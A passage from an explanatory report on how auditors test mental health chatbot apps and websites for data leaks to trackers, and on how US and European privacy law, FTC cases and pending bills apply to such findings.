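The same script on a shop's website might send the title "Men's Running Shoes". A chatbot developer can therefore disclose conversations by installing an ordinary analytics tool with its usual settings.

Some websites leaked the messages themselves. You.com put the user's message in the page's address, which advertising scripts routinely collect. Two other sites used a Microsoft tool that records visits for later replay, and it read the text in the message box.

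How auditors test a site can determine whether they find a leak. Of the nine leaking sites that Bekos and colleagues examined in more detail, three (QuillBot, Manus and ChatOn) leaked a title only after the user moved to an existing conversation. A test that stopped after one message would have missed all three. According to Bekos and colleagues, *Tracking Conversations* (Jazlan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) had tested 20 chatbots with a single message each.

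The health chatbots did better than the other specialised sites:

| Type of site | Requests to trackers per site | Share containing a title, message or email address |
|---|---|---|
| Education | 367 | 24% |
| Legal | 317 | 9% |
| Health | 124 | 3% |

Of the seven health sites, only iAsk's companion mode is listed as leaking conversations. It sent Google the title, the user's message and their email address in readable form, whereas most of the leaking education and legal sites sent a hash of the address. The health test used messages about anxiety, including "I've been feeling really anxious and having trouble sleeping lately".

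The researchers found no leaked conversations on the other six sites: Abby, AITherapistFree, Earkick, FeelBetterBot, Free AI (not a) Therapist and Wellzy. All seven sites contacted Google's trackers. The absence of leaks on the six is encouraging, but seven free sites are too few to represent the whole field, and the team tested each only briefly.

The tests also took place from the eastern United States, with all cookies accepted. Refusing cookies may help less than users expect. Rijo (2026) reports in *6 of 9 AI chatbots pass chat titles or links to trackers* that 80.8% of third-party services in Oliveira and colleagues' study remained active after users rejected cookies. That figure doesn't show how many of those services received conversation content.

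An auditor shouldn't apply the website rates to phone apps. An ordinary Android chat screen has no web page title for an analytics SDK to read. The SDK might instead record `ChatScreen`, the developer's name for the screen, which is the same for every conversation. But if an app displays its chat as an embedded web page, that page may load the same scripts as the website. The auditor can check the app's files for embedded pages, then look for conversation titles in its traffic.

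Oliveira and colleagues found leaks on six of nine websites and in three of eight Android apps. The samples are small, but the difference is another reason to test a service's website and app separately.

### Whether a first screenshot can show a lack of consent

An app may also contact trackers before the user consents. Myers and colleagues report that nearly 93% of health apps "fail to provide users with a consent form". Their software opened each app on a test phone, waited 12 seconds and took a screenshot. Another program extracted the text from the screenshot and searched it for consent wording in the 43 languages used in the apps' descriptions. After taking the screenshot, the first program explored the app for 150 seconds, granting every permission.

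Many apps crashed or would not run, so the result covers 3,599 of the 10,688 apps in the sample. The program found consent wording in 253 of those 3,599 apps, or 7%.

A screenshot can show only that no consent form was visible 12 seconds after the first launch, and the app may still ask for consent later. CalmChat, for example, might open with a welcome screen and ask on the next one, or ask when the user creates an account, a stage the test did not reach.

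Some developers may show consent forms only to users in Europe, and the paper doesn't say where the test phones connected from. The program could also have missed forms. The researchers checked the 254 it detected and found only one false alarm, but this doesn't measure how many it missed.

The 7% figure may also make developers look better than they should. In 152 of the 253 apps, the consent wording came with a link to the privacy policy, and the researchers did not test whether users could refuse. A notice such as "By continuing, you accept our privacy policy" informs users without giving them a choice.

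The paper also reports consent rates by popularity and region, such as 4.98% for apps with over a million installs and 3.10% for apps from European developers. These rates are probably too low. All four popularity groups have rates below 5%, which is impossible if the overall rate is 7% and the groups cover the same apps. The calculation appears to include apps that the researchers could not test.

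A missing form matters most if the app is already collecting personal data. The researchers' definition of this privacy threat requires both the missing form and the data collection, but the 93% figure counts every app without a form. Of those 3,346 apps, 249 (7.4%) collected the advertising ID during the test, though another passage of the paper gives 356, which would be 10.6%. The true share collecting personal data could be higher, because the test covered only device identifiers, network details and email addresses, and lasted less than three minutes.

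Apps with consent forms collected the advertising ID about as often: 21 of the 253 did (8.3%), and 17 of those 21 forms (81%) did not mention it. The paper reports that only 7.1% of apps with forms exceeded the consent they had obtained, and concludes that developers who ask for consent generally respect its limits. But that percentage is a share of all 253 apps, most of which were not observed collecting anything.

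Traffic capture allows a better test. The auditor starts recording, opens the app without touching the screen, and notes which trackers the app contacts. They then refuse consent and use the app, and repeat the test on a fresh install, this time accepting. If CalmChat sends the advertising ID before the user answers or after they refuse, the recording shows it.

Kollnig and colleagues, cited by Georgiou and colleagues, combined the two kinds of evidence for 1,297 Android apps of all types. They found that 71.3% contacted trackers at launch, but only 9.9% asked for consent. Screenshots alone would not have shown that many apps contacted trackers without asking.

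### Beyond the first server

Network traffic recorded on the phone can be followed only as far as the first server, so it can't show whether CalmChat's backend then notified an advertising company that the user had been active.

A developer could improve an app's audit results without improving users' privacy. Suppose CalmChat removes Facebook's SDK but starts sending Facebook the same events from its backend. The scan would find one fewer tracker and the app would no longer contact Facebook, but Facebook would receive as much data as before. Bekos and colleagues note that researchers have already studied this kind of server-side tracking on websites.

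Users in some places can ask a company who has received their data. Georgiou and colleagues cite a study by Samarin and colleagues that compared the traffic of 109 apps with developers' answers to such requests under California law. Only 36% of the developers who replied disclosed the categories of recipients, as the law requires. An auditor can use an app's traffic to find trackers missing from an answer, but not to check what the answer says about an AI provider that only the app's backend contacts.

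The table shows where an auditor can find the answers to some common questions.

| Question | Source of the answer | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Can the app ask for the microphone? | Files | Doesn't show whether it ever records |
| Whose SDKs does the app contain? | Files | Renamed code can hide some |
| Does the app contain a permanent key? | Files | Doesn't show everything the key gives access to |
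| Does the app contact an advertising company? | Traffic | Covers only the features tested |
| Does it contact trackers before the user agrees? | Traffic | May differ by country |
| Does the phone send messages or titles to a tracker? | Traffic | Requires readable contents |
| Which AI provider answers the messages? | Usually servers and contracts | The policy may name a provider, but outsiders can't confirm it |
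| Does the backend send data to advertisers? | Servers and contracts | Invisible from the phone |
| How long does the AI provider keep messages, and does it train on them? | Servers and contracts | Published terms may differ from the developer's contract |
| Does deleting an account remove every copy? | Servers and contracts | A test account shows only that the login has stopped working |
| Which employees can read conversations? | Servers and contracts | Requires access records |

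## Reporting the findings and enforcing the law

An auditor who finds a fault in a health chatbot must rely on the developer to fix it, though a regulator or court can sometimes force the developer to act. All three need a report precise enough to check.

### Telling the developer

The auditor normally starts with a private report to the developer. For an exposed key in CalmChat, it might read:

```
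App: CalmChat 4.2.1, downloaded from Google Play on 3 November 2026
File: SHA-256 9b1e…
Finding: permanent cloud key in assets/config.json
Tests: none. We have not used the key or kept a copy.
Repair: revoke the key, then issue temporary credentials from your server
Publication: planned for 1 February 2027
```

The report gives the key's location but not the key itself, because the message may pass through an outside company that runs the developer's support inbox.

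Security researchers often give developers about 90 days to fix a problem before publishing it, but the right delay depends on what a stranger could do with the finding. Knowing that CalmChat's privacy policy omits an analytics company doesn't help anyone attack its users, so the auditor can publish that soon after giving the developer a chance to correct mistakes. The auditor should keep a working key or an open database of conversations private until the developer has revoked the key or secured the database. If the developer doesn't answer, the auditor can ask the cloud company to contact them.

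Georgiou and colleagues did not print Rocky's Amazon key in their paper, but they named the app, listed two versions that contain the key and explained what the app uses it for. Rocky's developer had not replied by 19 November 2026, four days after the researchers wrote, and the researchers don't say whether the key still works. If it does, anyone with one of those versions could extract a working key. The researchers could have published their other findings about Rocky and left this one out.

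### Naming the app

Wairimu and Iwaya withheld the names of the 16 chatbots they studied because of unspecified "legal constraints". They reported the vulnerabilities through the contacts in the apps' privacy policies, although two apps had no publicly accessible policy. Four developers acknowledged the findings and said they would assess them internally. The study left any follow-up to future work, so readers can't tell whether the three open databases the researchers found are still open.

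Georgiou and colleagues named all 25 apps and wrote to every developer on 15 November. Three replied within four days. Limbic and Noah wrote mainly about permissions that they said their apps don't use. Hapday accepted that its privacy policy should have named the services the researchers had found, and on 18 November it published a version that lists AppsFlyer and Google Tag Manager, among others.

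Hapday's users can now find out more about where their data goes, but the new policy does not reduce how much data the app sends. The researchers named the app and published its tracker count, so anyone can check whether the policy covers all seven trackers in the July version.

The replies don't show that naming apps makes developers more responsive. Four of 16 developers replied to the study that kept apps anonymous, over an unstated period, and three of 25 replied within four days to the study that named them. The stronger reason to name an app is that its users can act on the findings and other researchers can check them. The main reasons not to are that a mistake can damage an innocent company, which may sue, and that naming the app can help attackers find a flaw.

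Withholding the apps' names gives only partial protection against attackers. Wairimu and Iwaya published their search terms, each app's approximate number of installs and, for most apps, the developer's country. A skilled attacker could repeat the searches and scan the likely matches, but an ordinary user would have little chance of finding out whether their own chatbot was in the study. An auditor can often avoid this problem by naming apps when reporting gaps in their policies, but withholding the names when reporting security flaws until the developers have fixed the flaws.

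### Why HIPAA usually doesn't apply

HIPAA, the US health privacy law, applies to most healthcare providers, health insurers and the companies that handle patient records for them. A developer that offers a chatbot directly to the public is usually none of these. HIPAA therefore may not protect what a user tells a chatbot about panic attacks, even if it protects the same information in a psychiatrist's notes.

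Many users don't know this. Georgiou and colleagues cite interviews by Kwesi and colleagues with 21 people who had used general-purpose chatbots for their mental health. Participants mistakenly believed that rules equivalent to HIPAA covered what they had typed.

HIPAA also doesn't cover the location data a phone gives off inside a hospital, as Scaturro and Zenda (2026) explain in *Your Phone Knows You’re at the Doctor, and Data Brokers Do, Too*. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, has ordered one data company to stop selling such data, but the order doesn't apply to the company's competitors.

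HIPAA may apply if a clinic supplies the chatbot to its patients, because the developer may then be handling records on the clinic's behalf. An auditor can't determine this from the APK, since it depends on the contract between the clinic and the developer.

### Cases about broken promises

The law US regulators have used most prominently against mental health services is Section 5 of the FTC Act, which prohibits "unfair or deceptive acts or practices". To prove deception, the FTC must show that a statement or omission is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choices. It does not have to prove that the company meant to deceive.

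BetterHelp, which matches people with human therapists online, promised customers it would use their health data only for limited purposes. But the FTC said it gave email addresses, IP addresses and information from health questionnaires to Facebook, Snapchat, Criteo and Pinterest for advertising. In 2023 BetterHelp agreed to pay $7.8 million, without admitting wrongdoing. The FTC's order bans it from sharing health data for advertising and restricts its use of other personal data to target former visitors. The FTC called this its first action to return money to consumers whose health data a company had compromised.

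The evidence against BetterHelp came from more than one kind of source. Fortune (2023) reported that the FTC accused the company of falsely denying 2020 news reports about its data sharing. The FTC's complaint also described lists of customers' email addresses that BetterHelp had uploaded to Facebook. An auditor could not have found these uploads by reading the APK, because uploads from a company's own computers leave no trace in an app.

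Cerebral, a telehealth company, used tracking pixels, small pieces of code that report what visitors do on a website. One pixel sent Meta people's answers to Cerebral's mental health survey, along with identifying information, according to The Markup (2024). Journalists found such leaks by testing telehealth websites. Cerebral also reviewed its own data sharing, and in 2023 it reported to the US health department a breach affecting more than 3.1 million people, as TechTarget recounts. The company described this as a breach of HIPAA-protected data, according to the FTC complaint quoted by MediaPost, so the case is an exception to the usual gap in HIPAA coverage.

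The complaint alleged that information had reached 20 or more other companies. According to Inside Privacy, the data included persistent identifiers, questionnaire answers, and records of what people did on Cerebral's website and apps. Cerebral agreed in 2024 to pay more than $7 million. That sum can't all be attributed to the tracking, because the FTC also accused Cerebral of making subscriptions hard to cancel.

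Cerebral's privacy policies had mentioned the data sharing. According to The HIPAA Journal, the FTC still treated the practice as deceptive because the disclosure was deeply buried and the company had said elsewhere that it would not share data for advertising without consent. An auditor should save the sign-up screens as well as the policy, because a disclosure in the policy may not excuse a false promise made during sign-up.

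The case closest to an SDK audit concerns Flo, a period-tracking app. The Wall Street Journal tested the app's traffic in 2019 and found that it sent Facebook information about users' periods and pregnancy plans. Users sued, and in August 2025 a jury found that Meta, Facebook's parent company, had recorded private communications without consent, in violation of California law. Myers and colleagues wrongly describe the verdict as a finding that tracking had breached the app's own privacy policy. Flo had already settled. An SDK's maker, as well as the app's developer, can therefore be liable for what the SDK collects.

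### The breach rule and state laws

The FTC also enforces the Health Breach Notification Rule, which requires companies outside HIPAA that keep personal health records to tell users and the FTC about a breach. Amendments in 2024 clarify that the rule can cover health apps and that a breach includes unauthorised sharing by the company itself, as well as a hack. The FTC first used the rule in 2023, against GoodRx, a prescription discount service that had sent health information to advertising companies. Journalists at Consumer Reports had already found some of that sharing by testing the service.

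Whether the rule covers a chatbot depends partly on whether the app can draw information from more than one source. If CalmChat's manifest includes a permission to read step counts and its code adds them to the user's mood diary, an auditor has evidence that the app combines what the user types with data from the phone.

Several states have gone further than federal law:

- **California** has required businesses that run mental health apps to follow its medical confidentiality law since 2023. Its general privacy law also requires larger businesses to disclose the categories of third parties that receive personal information.
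- **Washington's** My Health My Data Act requires consent for collecting or sharing health data beyond what the requested service needs, and lets users sue.
- **Utah's** 2025 law on mental health chatbots restricts companies from selling or sharing users' messages and identifiable health information, with exceptions for services that the chatbot needs to work.

The same finding can have different consequences under these laws. Suppose an SDK in CalmChat sends the text of a user's message to an advertising company. Utah's law directly covers this because it applies to what users type. If the SDK sends only a record that someone opened the app, the regulator would first have to argue that the record is identifiable health information. Washington's law defines health data broadly enough to make that argument easier.

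The rules are changing quickly. State legislators introduced nearly 100 bills specifically about chatbots in 2026, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026). An auditor who cites a state rule should give its date and check that it has taken effect.

### Bills before Congress

Two federal proposals would narrow the gap that HIPAA leaves. The first, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Health and Location Data Protection Act of 2026* (2026), defines health data to include information that people reveal through "prompts or other information entered into an artificial intelligence system". It would ban data brokers from selling or sharing such data, and anyone else from supplying it to them.

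The bill defines a broker, roughly, as a company that provides people's data to others in return for something of value, without having collected it directly from those people. CalmChat could not sell its users' messages to a broker without the users' valid authorisation. It could still send the messages to an AI provider that only answers them, because that provider's product is its answers rather than the users' data.

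An advertising SDK is a harder case because its maker could argue that it collects data directly from the phone and so isn't a broker, or that it sells advertising space rather than data. The bill would give the FTC up to 180 days after enactment to define "data" and issue its final rules, which might settle some of these arguments.

Violators could face a penalty of up to 15% of their parent company's annual revenue, and individuals could sue. According to the sponsors' summary, reproduced by Capitol Releases, the bill would also ban brokers from collecting health data, but the House text bans only selling and sharing it.

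U.S. Senator Elizabeth Warren introduced the *Health and Location Data Protection Act of 2026* on 13 July 2026, and the Senate referred it to its Commerce Committee.

The second proposal, the Health Information Privacy Reform Act, has advanced further. A Senate committee approved it 22 to 0 on 30 July, according to *The Senate Rewrote HIPRA*, an analysis by Sahha, a company that sells health data software. The bill would give the health department 18 months to write privacy, security and breach rules for health information outside HIPAA. It would also require rules on how much health information companies may use to train or operate an AI model.

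The committee removed a requirement that would have applied before those rules were written. Apps that generate wellness data would have had to tell users in plain language that HIPAA didn't protect that data, and let them opt out. This may have been the most useful part of the original bill for users who wrongly think HIPAA covers their chatbot.

Neither proposal is law as of early December 2026. If Congress doesn't pass them before its current term ends in early January, both will lapse and their supporters will have to reintroduce them.

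### European duties and the Replika fine

The GDPR applies to chatbot companies that offer their services to people in the European Union, wherever the companies are based. Unlike HIPAA, it protects health data regardless of who holds it. Two of its requirements are especially relevant to an app audit.

The first is the duty to disclose recipients, by name or by category. EU regulators' guidelines, quoted by Georgiou and colleagues, say the information provided "will generally be the named recipients" and that any categories should be as specific as possible. The duty covers companies that process data on the developer's behalf, such as crash-reporting services. Google's store label exempts many of these, so a developer can complete the label correctly and still omit a recipient that the GDPR requires it to disclose.

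Users can also ask for more detail than the policy gives. In a 2023 case about Austria's postal service, the EU's highest court ruled that when people ask a company who has received their data, it must generally name the recipients rather than just list the categories they fall into.

The second requirement is consent. European electronic privacy rules require an app to get consent before it reads a phone's advertising ID for tracking, and the GDPR sets the standard for that consent. Myers and colleagues note that regulators have consistently rejected other legal grounds for behavioural advertising. Health data has extra protection, and a commercial chatbot will usually need explicit consent to process it. A recording of tracking before the user has agreed is therefore much better evidence about consent than the SDK's presence in the app file.

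In April 2025, Italy's data protection authority fined Replika's developer €5 million. Georgiou and colleagues report that the regulator found the company's privacy information and age checks inadequate. They argue that many therapy apps face a similar risk, since about half of those they studied name none of their trackers.

The comparison is reasonable for apps with poor privacy notices, but the reported violations don't include undisclosed SDKs. The case began with press reports and the regulator's own tests of the chatbot, which gave replies unsuitable for children. The fine shows that European regulators will act against a companion app, but it doesn't show that they would fine one because of a tracker scan.

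Rauh, Blankvoort and colleagues (2026) read the policies of five companion apps for *Playing Games with My Heart* and found problems closer to those in the Replika case. The policies of Linky and Nomi said the companies could use data for "any purpose", although the GDPR requires specific purposes. HiWaifu's terms left it unclear whether other companies could receive users' messages. The researchers believe regulators could investigate such failings immediately under existing law. For these complaints, a saved copy of the policy provides most of the evidence, and the app's code adds little.

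### From a finding to a case

Suppose that CalmChat's welcome screen says "Your answers are private and never shared". An auditor finds that version 4.2.1 includes an SDK from AdNet, an invented advertising company. CalmChat's privacy policy mentions neither AdNet nor advertising. The decompiled code also contains an instruction to send AdNet an event called `anxiety_test_finished` when the user completes a questionnaire.

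| Question | What the file proves | What a regulator would still have to obtain |
|---|---|---|
| Did CalmChat make the promise? | The sentence is in the app's text | Proof that users saw it, such as a recording of the sign-up screens |
| Could AdNet receive data? | The app contains the SDK and code that sends it an event | Captured traffic or AdNet's logs |
| What did AdNet learn? | The event's name and the fields the code attaches | The data that actually arrived, including any identifiers |
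| How did AdNet use it? | Nothing | AdNet's records and its contract with CalmChat |
| How many people did it affect? | Nothing about numbers, though older APKs may show when the SDK first appeared | User totals and server logs for each version |
| Did users agree? | The wording of any consent screen in the file | Records of what users chose and whether the app respected it |

The file gives the regulator good reason to ask questions, but does not prove that CalmChat broke its promise. The company might have turned the event off through a setting on its server. It might also argue that the event reveals only that someone finished a test, not their answers. If the code also attached the user's score to the event, the conflict with the promise would be much clearer.

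The auditor can fill one of the gaps by running the same version of the app and capturing its traffic. Recording the event as it leaves the phone with an advertising ID would show that the sharing happened at least once. The auditor cannot find out what AdNet then did with the data, but the FTC can demand internal documents and testimony from both companies.

A European regulator could start from a weaker finding. The GDPR requires a company to demonstrate that it complies, so the regulator could ask CalmChat to explain what AdNet receives and on what legal basis. A CalmChat user in the EU could also file a formal complaint and attach the audit. The regulator would still need to establish that AdNet received personal data, because AdNet isn't a recipient if its SDK never sends it any.

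### The developers' side

Georgiou and colleagues warn against treating their findings as direct evidence of deliberate misconduct. Developers may copy a standard privacy policy, misunderstand the law or add an SDK without realising what it collects. An SDK update can also change what the app collects without the developer writing any new code. Some SDKs bring in others, so the change can come from an SDK the developer never chose.

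That explanation is less convincing for the most common trackers, because their makers publish what the SDKs collect and their terms often require developers to tell users. Google, for example, requires apps that use its analytics to disclose that they do and to explain how the service collects and processes data. Under its Crashlytics terms, developers must have a policy stating that third parties such as Google receive and process user information. A developer whose policy doesn't mention Google may therefore be breaking a contract as well as a privacy law.

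Ignorance is also a limited legal defence. The FTC doesn't have to prove intent to show deception. The EU's highest court ruled in 2019 that a website which embedded Facebook's "Like" button shared responsibility for the data that the button collected and sent to Facebook. By the same reasoning, a developer who builds Facebook's SDK into a chatbot would share responsibility for the data the SDK sends. A regulator may still be more lenient with a company that promptly removes an inherited SDK than with one that ignores a warning.

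Developers have a stronger argument for not naming recipients. Both the GDPR and California's privacy law let them list categories instead, and the European guidelines that favour names are not law. A policy that names no trackers can therefore meet the legal minimum if its categories are specific enough. CalmChat's policy doesn't mention advertising, so it would still fall short if AdNet received personal data.
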